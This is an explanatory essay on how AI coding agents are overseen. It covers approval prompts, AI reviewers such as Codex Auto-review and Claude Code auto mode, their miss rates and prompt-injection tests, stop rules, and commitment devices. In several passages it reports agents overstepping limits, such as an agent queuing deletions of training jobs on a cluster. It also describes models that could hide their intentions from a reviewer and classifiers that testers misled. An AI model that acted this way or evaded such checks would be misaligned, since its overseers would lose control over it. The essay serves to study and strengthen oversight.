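Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted space where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. Under manual approval, it had to ask before doing anything else, including routine downloads. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frustrated users switched to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox enforces no limits. Others wrote permanent exceptions. At OpenAI, a sizable minority let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. Because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, that exception allows much of what the approval prompts were meant to catch.

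Claude Code's users did much the same. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It found that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed tools such as Python, which is nearly equivalent. Both companies published these findings while promoting a replacement for the prompts, but the rules are a record of what users chose.

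The earlier figure, that users accept 93% of prompts, comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It is better evidence of the burden of prompts than of carelessness, since 93 of every 100 interruptions ended with the agent doing what it had proposed. Careful reviewers would also accept most requests when most are harmless. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get bored, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, though these are different requests.

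### A second model as the approver

Both companies now offer a mode in which a separate AI model judges risky actions, and people get involved only rarely.

OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second Codex agent approves or denies the request, taking into account what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely damage. Trębacz and colleagues wanted a separate reviewer because an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle. They illustrate the system with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

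| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the AI reviewer | 720 |
| Of those, approved | 713 |
| Of those, denied | 7 |

Codex continued by a safer route after four of the seven denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone and, at 30 seconds each, taken six hours to answer. Even at ten minutes each, the three remaining requests would take only half an hour. The proportions depend on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is.

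Anthropic's version is Claude Code's auto mode. It became the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Read-only actions and routine project edits go ahead without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands, go to a *classifier*, a model that allows or blocks each one.

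The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
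|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system bearable to use, but it lets more dangerous actions through. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then over 10,000 actions the second stage prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through one more dangerous action. That is a good trade if the dangerous action would lose an afternoon's work, but not if it would lose a customer database.

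The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, but human reviewers do not have this protection.

Such a check can sometimes prevent a lot of harm. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

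### What the AI reviewers miss

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the Wilson interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a pull request has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

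OpenAI's figures come from invented cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overreaching actions and 99.3% of the main *prompt injections*, which are instructions placed in text the agent reads, such as a web page, to hijack it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that it is no defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model's requests may look harmless.

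Anthropic later commissioned outside tests of prompt injection. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The Claude result is limited evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate with full access was 19.03%, so Auto-review was associated with a drop of more than two-thirds. The testers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

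Auto mode does worse on harder tests. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code requests that were deliberately vague about which files, jobs or services they covered. Auto mode let most of the unsafe actions through, partly because the classifier does not check some kinds of action. Ji and colleagues stress that their result is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work. They tested an early version, and Anthropic has since added many rules. But people do give vague instructions, and may well do so more often when they expect the system to catch mistakes.

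An AI reviewer can also be wrong because it judges a command by its wording, when the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on the code it calls. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an approver that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project, with no network access, and then judges what changed. If it refuses, the system restores the earlier state. On one set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with this approver, 14.8% with auto mode (tested with a substitute classifier model), and 19.7% when nothing checked the agent.

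Approval typically took about three seconds, so the method adds little delay. It cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a message already sent, so the network has to be off. A human reviewer could use the same information, because a screen showing that a command would shrink a database by a third is easier to judge than the command itself.

### People and AI on the same commands

Neither company's first account of its system reports testing people on the same dangerous actions as the system. Trębacz and colleagues checked Auto-review against requests that users had approved, which shows whether it obstructs ordinary work, but not whether people would have caught the dangers it catches. Some of Anthropic's 52 cases were found because an employee had refused the action, so the cases can't show how often people miss such actions.

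Anthropic filled this gap in August 2026. In its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, it also ran auto mode on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 89%. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

As Willison points out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through. Adding these testers as a second check would barely have helped, raising the share stopped to only 89.6%. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have refused about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

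The commands in this experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode is weakest when the danger depends on what the user meant. The experiment could not measure the user's advantage in those cases. For example, a developer who asked for old branches to be deleted knows whether that included a colleague's. The result therefore supports replacing routine prompts with a classifier, but it is poor evidence that a classifier should settle doubts about what the user wants.

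Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would be lower there even if serious harm were just as common.

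### Stopping after repeated refusals

In both systems, the agent learns when an action is blocked and can look for a safer way to continue. If the classifier refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals but not the total, so refusals spread across a long session can also trigger a pause.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar rule. Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Because old denials drop out of the count, a turn doesn't trip the rule merely by being long. Auto mode keeps a running total, so length alone can eventually trip its rule. If it refused 0.4% of harmless actions, it would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 of them.

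In Anthropic's original design, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, such a run now continues, but the refused action is still blocked. The change may avoid many pointless failures, since repeated refusals usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. But it also means that a persistent agent is no longer halted when nobody is there to notice it. A firm that wants unattended agents to stop has to add its own rule.

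Even in its original form, this rule responded to the agent's conduct and took no account of whether anyone was reviewing the work. A rule based on the reviewer's silence has the opposite gap:

| Situation | Stop after repeated refusals | Stop after the reviewer's silence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps trying blocked actions while the reviewer is active | Halts | Keeps running |
| The agent works without refusals while the reviewer is away all weekend | Keeps running | Halts |
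| The AI reviewer approves one harmful action | Keeps running | Halts only if the reviewer is also silent, perhaps too late |

A firm can use both rules because they catch different failures, but it has to choose the second one carefully. Nuro, a company that uses auto mode, leaves research agents running overnight and reviews their finished pull requests in the morning. A 30-minute timer would stop those agents every night. A cap on unreviewed pull requests would let them work through the night and still stop them if nobody read the results for several days.

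### What people gain and lose

People may pay better attention to fewer requests. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual permission requests, and experiments on visual search show that people miss fewer targets when targets are common. A classifier makes dangerous actions a larger share of what a person reviews. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a person approving each one sees one dangerous action per thousand requests. At Anthropic's original error rates, auto mode would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. One in six blocked actions would be dangerous, so someone reviewing only blocked actions would have good reason to read them.

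In practice, most blocked actions never become requests for human approval, because the agent finds another way to do the task. The classifier also allows two of the ten dangerous actions without asking anyone. That is much better than a person who checks everything but catches only 13.6% of the dangerous actions, letting through eight or nine, but worse than a person who catches nine. For this reason Anthropic's engineers called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems. Hardly anyone could review 10,000 actions that carefully, but a careful person could review the 20 that touch the payment system.

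The user also loses practice and context, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. A request for approval that comes after three refusals is likely to concern an unusual case. Approving the blocked action switches auto mode back on, which makes approval the quickest way to get the agent moving again. It would help if the request also showed the user's original instruction and the other refused actions, so the user could see what the agent had been trying to do.

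A second checker can also make the first one careless. apenwarr describes factories where each team of inspectors relaxes because it expects another team to catch what it misses, and the workers making the product relax too. Neither company has measured whether developers write vaguer instructions or read finished work less closely once an AI reviewer checks the agent's commands, but this is plausible and could cancel some of the benefit.

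Automatic approval also sends more work to the next stage of review. According to Anthropic, auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Part of that difference may come from which users chose the mode, but faster agents should also produce more. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, so if a team's reviewers are already at capacity, the extra pull requests will mostly lengthen their queue.

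Some organisations are also automating this later review. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) describes a system at Meta that merges low-risk changes after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model. PyTorch, an open-source project for building AI models, now lets an AI reviewer approve its own maintainers' pull requests. People still handle the risky changes, but the arrangement depends heavily on the risk score, because no person will look at a dangerous change that gets a low score.

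A firm can check for such mistakes by having people fully review a random sample of the changes that the AI approved. If they find no serious fault in 60 changes, the share of faulty approvals is probably below 5%. Finding none in 300 lowers that limit to about 1%. These figures assume that the reviewers notice faults, so the sample should include planted faults to test whether they do. The work also keeps reviewers in practice, and they can take as long as they need because no agent is waiting for the answer.

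## Making the rule hard to waive

Whoever sets a stop rule also has to decide who can waive it, how quickly, and what they must give up to do so. A rule that is easy to waive holds only when nobody minds stopping. Suppose an agent halts the day before a release because 50 changes are unread. If the team's manager can raise the limit to 200 on a settings page, the agent will probably be running again within a minute.

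### Why people limit their own choices

People sometimes do better with fewer options, even though they could ignore the ones they don't want. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the power to back down, because the other side then has to adjust. He later applied the idea to a single person whose wishes change over time. Someone who sets an alarm in the evening may want to silence it in the morning, and can prevent this by leaving the clock across the room.

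In Homer, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and plug their own ears with wax. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) uses this story as a model for binding oneself. Two of its conditions are that the person must change something in the outside world, and that doing so must be easier than resisting the temptation would be later. A reviewer's private resolution to read everything fails the first condition. Giving a colleague the only password to the agent's limits meets both if the reviewer does it on a quiet Monday, when it takes little effort.

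*Commitment Devices* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) reviews the economics of these devices and distinguishes hard commitments, which carry actual penalties, from soft ones, whose penalties are only psychological. A saver who forfeits money for missing a deposit has made a hard commitment. The penalty for breaking a soft commitment is mainly the feeling of having let down oneself or one's community, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Count on Commitment*.

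Bryan and colleagues count an arrangement as a commitment device only if people enter into it to help fulfil their own plans. By that definition, a stop rule that a firm imposes on an unwilling reviewer is not a commitment device for the reviewer. It may still be one for the managers, if they set it because they expect to be tempted themselves.

### How much a waiver has to cost

Suppose that waiving a rule brings an immediate benefit B, such as meeting a deadline, and does expected harm H later. A manager planning ahead would want a waiver only when B is greater than H. Under pressure, people give later costs less weight, which economists represent by multiplying those costs by a number β between 0 and 1. If the waiver also carries an immediate penalty P, the manager will waive the rule when

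B > βH + P

If the expected harm H is $1,000 and β is 0.6, a manager who faces no penalty waives the rule whenever the deadline is worth more than $600. That includes cases between $600 and $1,000, which the manager would have ruled out in advance. A penalty of (1 − β)H, here $400, raises the threshold to $1,000, so the manager waives the rule only when the deadline is worth more than the expected harm.

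A penalty that is too small can be worse than none. If meeting the deadline is worth $800 and the penalty for a waiver is $100, the manager will still waive the rule. The waiver does $200 more harm than good, and the manager also pays the $100 penalty.

Penalties also work better when people feel them immediately, as when a manager has to phone a director before the waiver takes effect. If the penalty comes months later, as a poor performance review, the manager discounts it too, so it has to be (1 − β)H/β, or about $667, to have the same effect. These figures are invented, and nobody knows β for managers facing a release date, but the model helps explain what happened when economists offered people real commitments.

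### What people do when offered a commitment

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a Philippine bank to create an account that locked customers' savings until a date they had chosen or until they had saved an amount they had chosen. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group, even though most people offered it had turned it down. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account, so some of the people who need such a device recognise that they need it.

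Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account that they would pay into for six months before taking a urine test. They got their money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11% accepted. Smokers who were offered the account, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, and the effect persisted at 12 months.

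If the offer made no difference to smokers who declined it, the effect on those who accepted was about 3 ÷ 0.11, or 27 percentage points. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines* reports that 66% of the smokers who signed up failed to quit. So about 34 of every 100 who signed up quit, and about 7 of those would have quit anyway. J-PAL cautions that deposit collectors visited some customers frequently, and nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

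The same trial offered other smokers cue cards for managing cravings. More than 99% accepted the cards, which had no effect on quitting. A firm might see the same pattern if it asked its reviewers to choose between a reminder and a rule that stops their agent.

John (2018) found in *When Commitment Fails* that people can also choose terms that hurt them. She described the design in an earlier paper of the same title, written under the surname Hofmann. From a sample of 913 low-income people in the Philippines, she offered a random group an account with fixed regular deposits. Customers set their own goal, weekly deposit and default penalty. If they fell three deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged the penalty.

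The offer had a large effect on average savings, but 55% of customers defaulted and lost money. John suggests they may have chosen penalties too small to overcome their temptation to stop saving, which is the bad case in the model above. Her review of other studies, as summarised by Innovations for Poverty Action, found that often more than half of people who adopted a commitment failed to keep it. J-PAL (2021) reviewed 12 randomised evaluations covering 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

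A firm that makes its stop rule optional should therefore expect a minority of reviewers to turn it on. It should also be wary of letting reviewers choose how hard the rule is to waive, because people who underestimate their own temptation to waive it will make it too easy.

### From individuals to organisations

The savers and smokers committed their own money to their own goals. In a firm, the manager who waives a rule gets the credit for shipping on time while somebody else repairs the damage, so the manager may give later harm even less weight than an impatient saver does. The person who set the rule may also have left, and their successor may never have agreed with it.

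A firm that fines its own software team only moves money from one budget to another. A financial penalty is hard to waive only if someone outside the firm can collect it, such as a customer whose contract requires human review.

Elster had compared political constitutions to Ulysses tied to the mast, but in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely gave up the comparison, partly because constitutions often bind people other than those who wrote them. Most stop rules do too, since managers write them and reviewers have to follow them. But organisations have an advantage over a smoker trying to quit alone, because they can put another employee in charge of waivers.

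The percentages from the Philippines don't predict what software teams would do, but two of the patterns probably carry over. Few people volunteer for a restriction, and those who face a weak penalty will often accept it and break the rule.

### Ways to hold a rule in place

Firms have several devices to choose from, some of which are stop rules themselves while others protect a stop rule from changes:

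| Device | What triggers it | Who can undo it | What a lapse costs | Does it show attention? | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop on silence | No sign of the reviewer for a set time | Whoever controls the timer | The agent's working time | Only presence | A reflex or a script resets it |
| Two-person rule | A request for a listed action | Whoever controls the list | The action waits | Only that two people responded | The second person defers to the first |
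| Settings locked by someone else | An attempt to change the rule | The person with the key | Time, and having to ask | No | The keyholder agrees to everything |
| Expiring authority | A set time | Whoever can renew it | The agent's access | Only that someone renewed | Renewal becomes automatic |
| Staffing ratio | Too much output per reviewer | Management, or a regulator if it is law | Extra staff or idle agents | No, only that there is time to read | People count as reviewers while doing other work |
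| Public pledge | A condition that the pledger usually judges | The organisation that made it | Reputation | No | The organisation rewrites it |

A *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to act before something dangerous can happen. In US missile launch centres, two officers must turn their keys together, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. Many software teams have a milder version, in which someone other than the author must approve a change.

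Coding agents can undermine this version. If an agent submits a change from its own account and the developer who instructed it clicks "approve", the system records two parties, but only one is human. The rule should count only people, and it should not let whoever gave the agent the task approve the change.

The strength of a two-person waiver rule also depends on how independently the second person decides. Suppose a manager with a deadline would approve nine out of ten bad waivers and an unhurried colleague would approve three out of ten. About 27% get through if they judge separately, but 90% do if the colleague signs whatever the manager has signed.

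A *staffing ratio* fixes how much work each person may be responsible for. California, for example, limits how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse. For agents, the ratio should depend on output:

reviewers needed = number of agents × items per agent per day ÷ items one reviewer can check per day

If each agent produces 40 items a day and each reviewer can check 25, five agents need eight reviewers. A limit of five agents per eight reviewers would work at that speed, but if a new version doubled the agents' speed, the limit would allow twice as much work as the reviewers could read. Few firms will want more reviewers than agents, so in practice a ratio like this would mostly slow the agents down. The ratio also guarantees only that reviewers have time to read the work.

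### Tesla's optional safeguards

The table's column on who can undo a device may matter most, as Tesla's Autopilot recall illustrates. On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, saying that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had been investigating Autopilot since 2021 and had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part.

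Tesla's remedy was a software update with new controls. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, one of them eventually suspended drivers from Autosteer (the steering part of Autopilot) if they repeatedly failed to show that they were taking responsibility for the car.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened another into whether Tesla's remedy was adequate. Carrier Management (2024) reports that the agency had concluded that a "weak driver engagement system" left a "critical safety gap". NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the notice that opened the new investigation, lists 20 crashes of vehicles that already had the update. It also cites Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could readily reverse that part.

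Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the update failed, because some crashes would have happened with any safeguard. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports better evidence from the agency's own tests, which found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began if the camera was obscured. Any improvement in the timing therefore seems to have depended on drivers leaving the camera uncovered.

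NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many owners turned on the optional controls. Tesla has since dropped the Autopilot name for new orders in the United States and Canada, but AutoConnectedCar's *RIP Telsa AutoPilot* (2026) reports that existing owners keep the software.

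A stop rule is easy to waive if a firm announces it for every coding agent but leaves the switch in each developer's own settings. An audit would find the rule installed on every laptop, even where developers had turned it off. The firm should count the agents on which the rule is active and prevent developers from changing the setting themselves. Ships have a similar restriction, under which only the master may change the bridge alarm's settings.

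### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Moving the switch to a higher level doesn't help if everyone at that level wants the same waiver. Anthropic faced this problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first published in September 2023. The policy matched levels of AI capability to safeguards. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

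The policy always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version's exception was broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

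Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026 and removed the general commitment to pause. The main reason the policy gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) adds that its capability thresholds were ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the matter. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, which is hard when the company itself is unsure of the risk. It also cites a political climate hostile to regulation and the need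 for safeguards that no company could build alone. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

One reason Holden Karnofsky gives for the rewrite, which he led, is that there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because admitting them would have required a pause or slowdown (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure. A reviewer whose agent will halt at 50 unread changes has a similar incentive to approve a few without reading them. In both cases, the people who would suffer from the halt also report the measurement that triggers it.

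Karnofsky still sees value in forcing functions. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to *jailbreak* (trick into giving prohibited help), because many departments had to cooperate on a goal they could reach. He thinks the later safeguards had no such effect because nobody knew how to achieve them. He expects public goals, which are soft commitments in Bryan and colleagues' terms, to keep much of their force because missing them would still embarrass people, annoy leaders and hurt performance reviews.

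The critics' main complaint is that people had relied on the promise. The blogger thezvi collects several critics' responses in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had told one sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, says he never believed in the policy. thezvi argues that breaking the policy will make Anthropic's next promises less credible and agreements between developers harder to reach.

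The two sides do agree on some points. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right, but wants Anthropic to answer for the broken promise. thezvi thanks the company for announcing the change before it had to break the commitment. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, especially because Anthropic will now publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, which they value for transparency. They still worry that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" and that other developers will weaken their own policies.

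Karnofsky argues persuasively that a commitment nobody can meet corrupts the judgements around it. But the critics are right that the promise, while people believed it, earned support and trust from those who wanted a company that would stop. Soft commitments work because breaking them damages that kind of trust, so a company that describes its policy as a living document, while its staff describe it as binding, gets the benefit of a hard commitment while making only a soft one.

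Version 3.0 kept some conditional commitments. If Anthropic is developing a model that could greatly accelerate research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. Both conditions depend on evidence about rivals that Anthropic admits it will often lack.

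Halting one coding agent for an afternoon is far less disruptive than pausing a whole company, and it won't let a competitor overtake the firm. The case is therefore weak evidence that ordinary stop rules will fail, but better evidence that nobody should be the sole judge of whether their own rule has triggered.

### When a waiver is the right decision

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a double-edged sword. If its authors anticipated the future correctly, it makes the wrong choice harder later, and if they didn't, it makes the right choice harder. Stop rules for agents can go wrong in the same way:

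- In an emergency, an agent may be halfway through restoring a failed website when its reviewer's phone runs out of battery.
- A limit may be badly set. A cap of 50 changes that suited large rewrites will stop an agent needlessly if it now makes one-line corrections.
- Conditions may change in ways nobody foresaw, as when a fault in the company's login system makes every reviewer look absent.

A lock without a workable override can be deadly. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that intruders could not force open. On many aircraft, the crew can enter an emergency code from outside, and the door opens after a short delay unless someone inside refuses. This lets the crew in if the pilots are unconscious, and lets the pilots keep out hijackers who have obtained the code. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit kept the captain locked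 out and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing all 150 people on board. The designers had let whoever was inside overrule the code, and had not allowed for that person being the danger.

People also tend to find unofficial ways around a rule that has no official override. The Codex users who switched to Full Access mode to avoid approval prompts waived far more than most of them needed to. It is better to allow narrow exceptions and record them.

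### Designing the override

Delaying waivers can discourage bad ones. A manager who asks for a higher cap on Thursday and gets it on Friday has a night to reconsider, and knows in advance that asking won't help meet Thursday's deadline. Under Britain's online gambling rules, customers can lower their deposit limit immediately but must wait at least 24 hours to raise it. Stop rules can work the same way, letting anyone tighten them immediately but requiring a delay before they are loosened.

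Delay hurts in real emergencies, so its value depends on how common they are. Suppose that a one-day wait costs $5,000 when the request is a true emergency. When it isn't, the wait leads 80% of people to drop the request, and each dropped request avoids $500 of harm. If a share s of requests are emergencies, the wait pays for itself when

0.8 × 500 × (1 − s) > 5,000 × s

That holds when fewer than about 7% of requests are emergencies. If one request in 20 is an emergency, delaying all 20 costs $5,000 and saves $7,600. A faster route for emergencies would avoid the $5,000 cost and keep most of the saving, as long as people don't describe every deadline as an emergency.

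The faster route can require a second person's approval. That person should be reachable when the request comes, have no stake in the deadline and be able to refuse a senior colleague without suffering for it. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a junior engineer on call at midnight will rarely refuse the head of the department. The firm might therefore choose somebody who reports to a different manager.

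Many hospitals use logs to handle a similar problem. A doctor can "break the glass" and open a restricted patient record immediately by giving a reason, and someone later checks whether the reason was good. This avoids delaying care in an emergency. But it deters misuse only if people believe the check will happen, and it can't undo harm, so it doesn't suit actions like deleting a live database.

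A firm can combine these methods according to what the person wants to do. The times here are only illustrative:

| Request | Who must agree | When it starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt the agent or tighten a limit | Any one person | At once | When two people agree to lift it |
| Let the agent finish one urgent job | The reviewer and the colleague on call | At once | When the job is done, or after two hours |
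| Raise a limit for a deadline | The manager and someone outside the team | The next day | After a week |
| Change the rule permanently | The rule's owner, after reading the log of waivers | After a week | At the next scheduled review |

Each waiver should have an end date because people tend to forget a temporary exception once the pressure is over. If the waiver expires automatically, the rule comes back without anyone having to remember it. Each waiver should also cover as little as possible. For example, permission to restore the website should not let the agent merge 50 other changes.

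Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy has some of these features. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report supporting that decision.

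These checks require other people's agreement, and Anthropic must publish its changes, but only by the day they take effect, so outsiders may have no time to object. Anthropic says it had issued three further versions by the end of May 2026. Frequent revisions don't necessarily weaken a policy, but a fixed notice period would let critics examine each change before it took effect. Williams and Freund suggest other additions that would take little effort, such as requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level.

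Someone who runs an agent alone, with no board or colleague on call, can have the hosting service hold any increase in the agent's limits for a day. They can also give a friend the password to the settings. A friend who refuses to hear any reasons can't be talked into a bad change, but could also miss a good reason for one. The friend should therefore hear the reason for each request and know in advance which reasons count.
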